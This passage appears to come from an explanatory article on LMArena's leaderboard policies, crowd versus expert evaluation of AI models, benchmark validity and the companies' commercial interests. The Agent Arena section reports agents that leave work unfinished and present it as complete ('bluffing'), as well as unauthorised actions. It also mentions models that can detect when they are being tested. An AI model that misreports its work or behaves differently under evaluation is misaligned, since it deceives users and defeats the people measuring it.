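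Removing a model can affect the rest of the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to little more than half in January 2025, and a model that left early was never tested on the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers had given the models very different strengths on the early and late tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on LMArena.

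### What LMArena changed

The paper ends with five recommendations. By October 2026 LMArena had adopted none of them in full, judging by its policy at that time, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | LMArena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Rejected; companies still receive them privately |
| Limit the number of private variants per company | Rejected; the only limit is the site's capacity |
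| Set clear rules for removing models | Partly adopted; there is a public list of retired models, but the criteria are only examples |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty most | Changed; public models usually have equal chances, with unspecified adjustments |
| Disclose all tests, removals and sampling rates | Partly adopted, for removals |

Instead of adopting the first recommendation, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes after its release. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to do this only when more than ten models were being privately tested in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't say how many fresh votes are needed. The rule addresses scores that were high by luck, but a company can still gain an advantage by releasing whichever of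 its tested models voters liked best.

In July 2026 LMArena went further and excluded all votes cast before July 1 from the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, according to its changelog, which doesn't give a reason.

Another rule addresses the mismatch between the tested and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is fully public must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the model until it can retest it.

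LMArena seems to have become less open. In its mid-2025 policy, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. The April 2026 version no longer included that promise and mentioned only "a fraction of the data", as does the current version.

Willison had asked for something simpler, a footnote beside each top score saying how many variants the company tested and how the others scored. The policy doesn't require one, so visitors still can't tell how many variants a company tried before it got a top score.

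## Crowd votes, expert judges and what a test should measure

If voters were careful and all models were tested under the same rules, LMArena's ranking would show quite accurately which answers people prefer. Whether a leaderboard should measure preference is a separate question, which researchers discuss as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures.

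*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. It divides a test into the quality it is meant to measure, the tasks that stand in for that quality, the scoring rule and the claim based on the score. The same score can support one claim but not another. An Arena score supports claims about what visitors prefer, and Edwin Chen's complaint is largely that labs and their customers use it to support claims about accuracy.

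### Asking ordinary users

For many requests, the person who asked is the best judge of the answer. Someone who needs a wedding toast knows which of two drafts they would read aloud. An expert can confirm that an explanation of compound interest is correct, but a beginner can better judge whether it is clear to beginners.

LMArena's founders add that visitors keep supplying new questions. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an interview by their investor a16z, they argued that tests judged only by experts are no longer enough and that fresh, subjective data is crucial for reliability. A company can't train a model on the answer to a question nobody has asked yet, and visitors ask about things no test designer would think of. Singh and colleagues, who criticised LMArena's rules on private testing, granted on their conference slides that large-scale user evaluation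 "done right" can provide a valuable signal.

The founders' supporters sometimes overstate this. Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the summary of a podcast interview with co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls the platform "immune to overfitting". But in Cohere's fine-tuning test, training on LMArena's conversations more than doubled a small model's win rate on similar questions, which suggests that overfitting is possible. Fresh prompts also don't stop a company from learning what voters like.

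The main weakness of preference is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so their votes measure accuracy least well when they most depend on it. The visitor who asked about cake pans could tell which reply was clearer, but would have had to work out the areas to tell which was right.

In the Hacker News thread that jumploops started, the commenter atleastoptimal thought the average person is no longer smart enough to give AI models a useful signal. Another commenter, gpm, replied that the cause is instead that unpaid people don't care enough to read closely. A site could fix much of the problem by rewarding effort if gpm is right, but if atleastoptimal is right, effort won't help and the problem will grow as models take on harder work. LMArena's newer categories for medicine, law and finance don't show which of them is right, because a visitor with a legal question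 may be a lawyer or a tenant facing eviction.

### Watching people work with agents

LMArena has gone some way beyond votes with Agent Arena, its ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records how the work goes. According to LMArena's account of the method, the first version combined five signals:

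- whether the user marks the task a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
- whether the user accepts the agent's attempts to fix a mistake
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, a model's effect is the gap between its average result and the average over all the models:

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E[Y \mid j]$$

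Here $Y$ is the outcome of a session, $m$ is the model and $M$ is the number of models. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average over all models is 60%, the model's effect on that signal is 10 points. LMArena then averages the effects across the signals. Because LMArena assigns models to users at random, a gap between models can't arise from one model attracting easier tasks or more generous users.

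In one week LMArena counted 160,480 tasks and more than 50,000 downloads. Writing code was the largest category of task, at 17.5%, and the downloads included office documents and images as well as code. People learn more about a program by running it than by skimming two descriptions of it.

But three of the five signals still depend on the user's satisfaction. LMArena reports that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who misses this will probably press the approve button, and the ranking will count the job as a success. According to its product changelog, LMArena added an Alignment Index in October 2026 that measures bluffing, unauthorised actions and false attribution. It also revised the Agent Arena signals in November.

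### Asking specialists

Chen prefers specialists as judges. On Lenny's Podcast, he described how Surge AI asks them to talk with a model about their own work. A physicist discusses their research, a teacher plans lessons, and a software engineer brings problems from the job. They test the code and check the equations before they rate anything. This method keeps the open-ended questions that make LMArena attractive but relies on judges who can recognise a wrong answer.

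Surge also rates the specialists. It records their keystrokes and how fast they answer, has other people review their work, and trains models on that work to see whether the models improve. Chen compared the system to Google's search engine, which has to remove spam and also find the best pages. The system partly addresses an objection that kazinator raised on Hacker News, that people who work for money will maximise their pay and not the quality of their judgements. An outsider can't easily tell how well it works. If Surge uses its experts' ratings to decide whether a model has improved, it is partly checking experts against other experts.

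Surge AI's most direct alternative to LMArena is *Hemingway-bench*, a leaderboard for creative, business and everyday writing. Like LMArena, it uses blind comparisons of two answers, but its judges are professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, who also score qualities such as truthfulness, coherence and humour and explain their choices. The launch post reports more than 5,000 comparisons and describes ten models, so each model probably took part in about 1,000, which is also LMArena's minimum for listing a model.

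Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places at launch. By August 2026 the table had 35 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash second at 1075. The order below first place is uncertain, because the margin of error for second place overlaps with those of the next twelve models.

It is hard to tell how much the experts disagree with LMArena's voters. Llama 4 Maverick came 34th of 35 on Hemingway-bench. Its experimental version had done very well on LMArena, but its released version had ranked low there, so if Surge tested the released version, both groups ranked it low. Gemini 3 Flash, the first leader of Hemingway-bench, came 16th of 18 in an Agent Arena ranking from June 2026, but the two rankings test different skills, such as writing a bedtime story and repairing software. A fair comparison would give both groups the same writing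 prompts. Surge's post instead compares its experts with EQ-Bench, a writing test graded by an AI model, and reports agreement as low as 43%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Experts have their own tastes too. In one prompt, a parent asked for a speech thanking school staff who had supported the family while a child was in hospital, and wanted to "really" show emotion. Surge's judge chose the plainer of two speeches and called the other overly poetic. Most professional writers would probably agree, but the parent, who had to give the speech, might not have.

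Expert judgement is also expensive. If it takes 20 minutes to read two stories and explain a choice, 5,000 comparisons take nearly 1,700 hours of professional time. Outsiders also see only a few sample judgements, and their wording can vary between published versions. In Surge's launch post, a judge calls one story "quite creative and original", but in the leaderboard's version of the same explanation, the judge calls it "brilliant".

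### Tests with fixed answers

An answer key would have settled the cake-pan question without relying on anyone's taste, which is the main advantage of fixed-answer tests. They also take little work to score, anyone with the questions can repeat them, and a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score.

Chen doesn't trust benchmarks "at all", because many contain wrong answers and because labs can easily train towards a clear right answer. Chen raised the first complaint some years ago in *HellaSwag or HellaBad?*, which reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a popular test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage. Chen also told Lenny's Podcast that labs adjust their instructions to a model, or the number of times they run it, to get a better score.

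Bean and colleagues' findings lend considerable support to Chen's criticism. Their 29 reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53% offered evidence that their test was valid. But the review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the labs' own tests, and when second reviewers repeated 46 of the assessments, agreement was only moderate.

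The reviewers' worked example, GSM8K, is a set of grade-school word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer matches the key. They judged the test generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but were more cautious about treating a high score as proof of general logical reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals were in their training data. So Chen is right that scores on a well-known test can rise faster than ability.

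Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If a reasoning test measures reasoning, its ranking of models should match those of other reasoning tests better than those of, for example, knowledge tests. The benchmarks often failed this check. That might be because strong models are good at most things, in which case even valid tests would produce similar rankings. This explanation is less convincing for BBQ, a test for social bias. Its accuracy score matched reasoning tests better than it matched other bias tests, and it is often the only bias figure that companies report with a new model.

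Chen's examples from 2025 are now partly out of date. Chen thought it crazy that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet still had trouble reading PDFs. Models have since moved well past olympiad problems into research mathematics. LMArena now also ranks them on documents, though a ranking doesn't show how often the best model misreads a table. Chen also said that models failed "catastrophically" in messy simulated workplaces with long chains of steps, which no longer holds as a general description. Agent Arena sessions average more than 16 tool calls, and in one week more than 3,400 sessions involved very long chains of steps, mostly for real work.

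Surge itself uses tests with fixed answers when they suit its purpose. For Riemann-bench, its test of research mathematics, two independent experts solved every problem from scratch before Surge accepted it. That addresses Chen's worry about wrong answers, but not the worry about training towards the test. To show that its coding data works, Surge also reported gains on outside benchmarks, including 20 percentage points on SWE-Marathon.

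### Two companies with the same customers

Surge and LMArena both sell evaluations to AI labs, so each profits if the labs trust its method. Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, by Chen's account, mostly for the kind of expert work he recommends over crowd votes. When Lenny Rachitsky asked which lab was doing better than the rest, Chen named Anthropic and praised its "very principled view". Anthropic is a Surge customer, and Surge has since recruited and reviewed the human researchers whose work was a baseline in an Anthropic study. But Anthropic's main rivals are customers too, so praising one lab could annoy the others. Surge's post also attacked Meta by name.

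LMArena sells detailed evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by the law firm that advised it. Its annualised revenue was then $30 million. By June, its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, as Constantin reported. A new funding round in October valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The criticism has not visibly hurt its standing. In October it was still adding the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to its rankings, according to its leaderboard changelog.

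IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that LMArena's funding announcement argued for a neutral third party and said that fixed tests stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested. Angelopoulos has called the public leaderboard a charity and said that no company can pay to be listed or removed. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a company that depends on a few large customers may still hesitate to adopt rules they dislike.

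A company's unsupported claim is weak evidence when the company stands to gain from it, because it would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Surge would gain if people believed crowd votes were worthless, even if the votes were excellent, and LMArena would gain from a reputation for neutrality even if it had favourites. But anyone can check that the two cake pans differ in size. Dismissing Surge's evidence because of what it sells would also mean dismissing LMArena's replies and the Cohere researchers' study, and few people without a stake know the subject as well.

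The interests matter most where outsiders can't check, as with Surge's 500 votes and the scores of LMArena's private variants.
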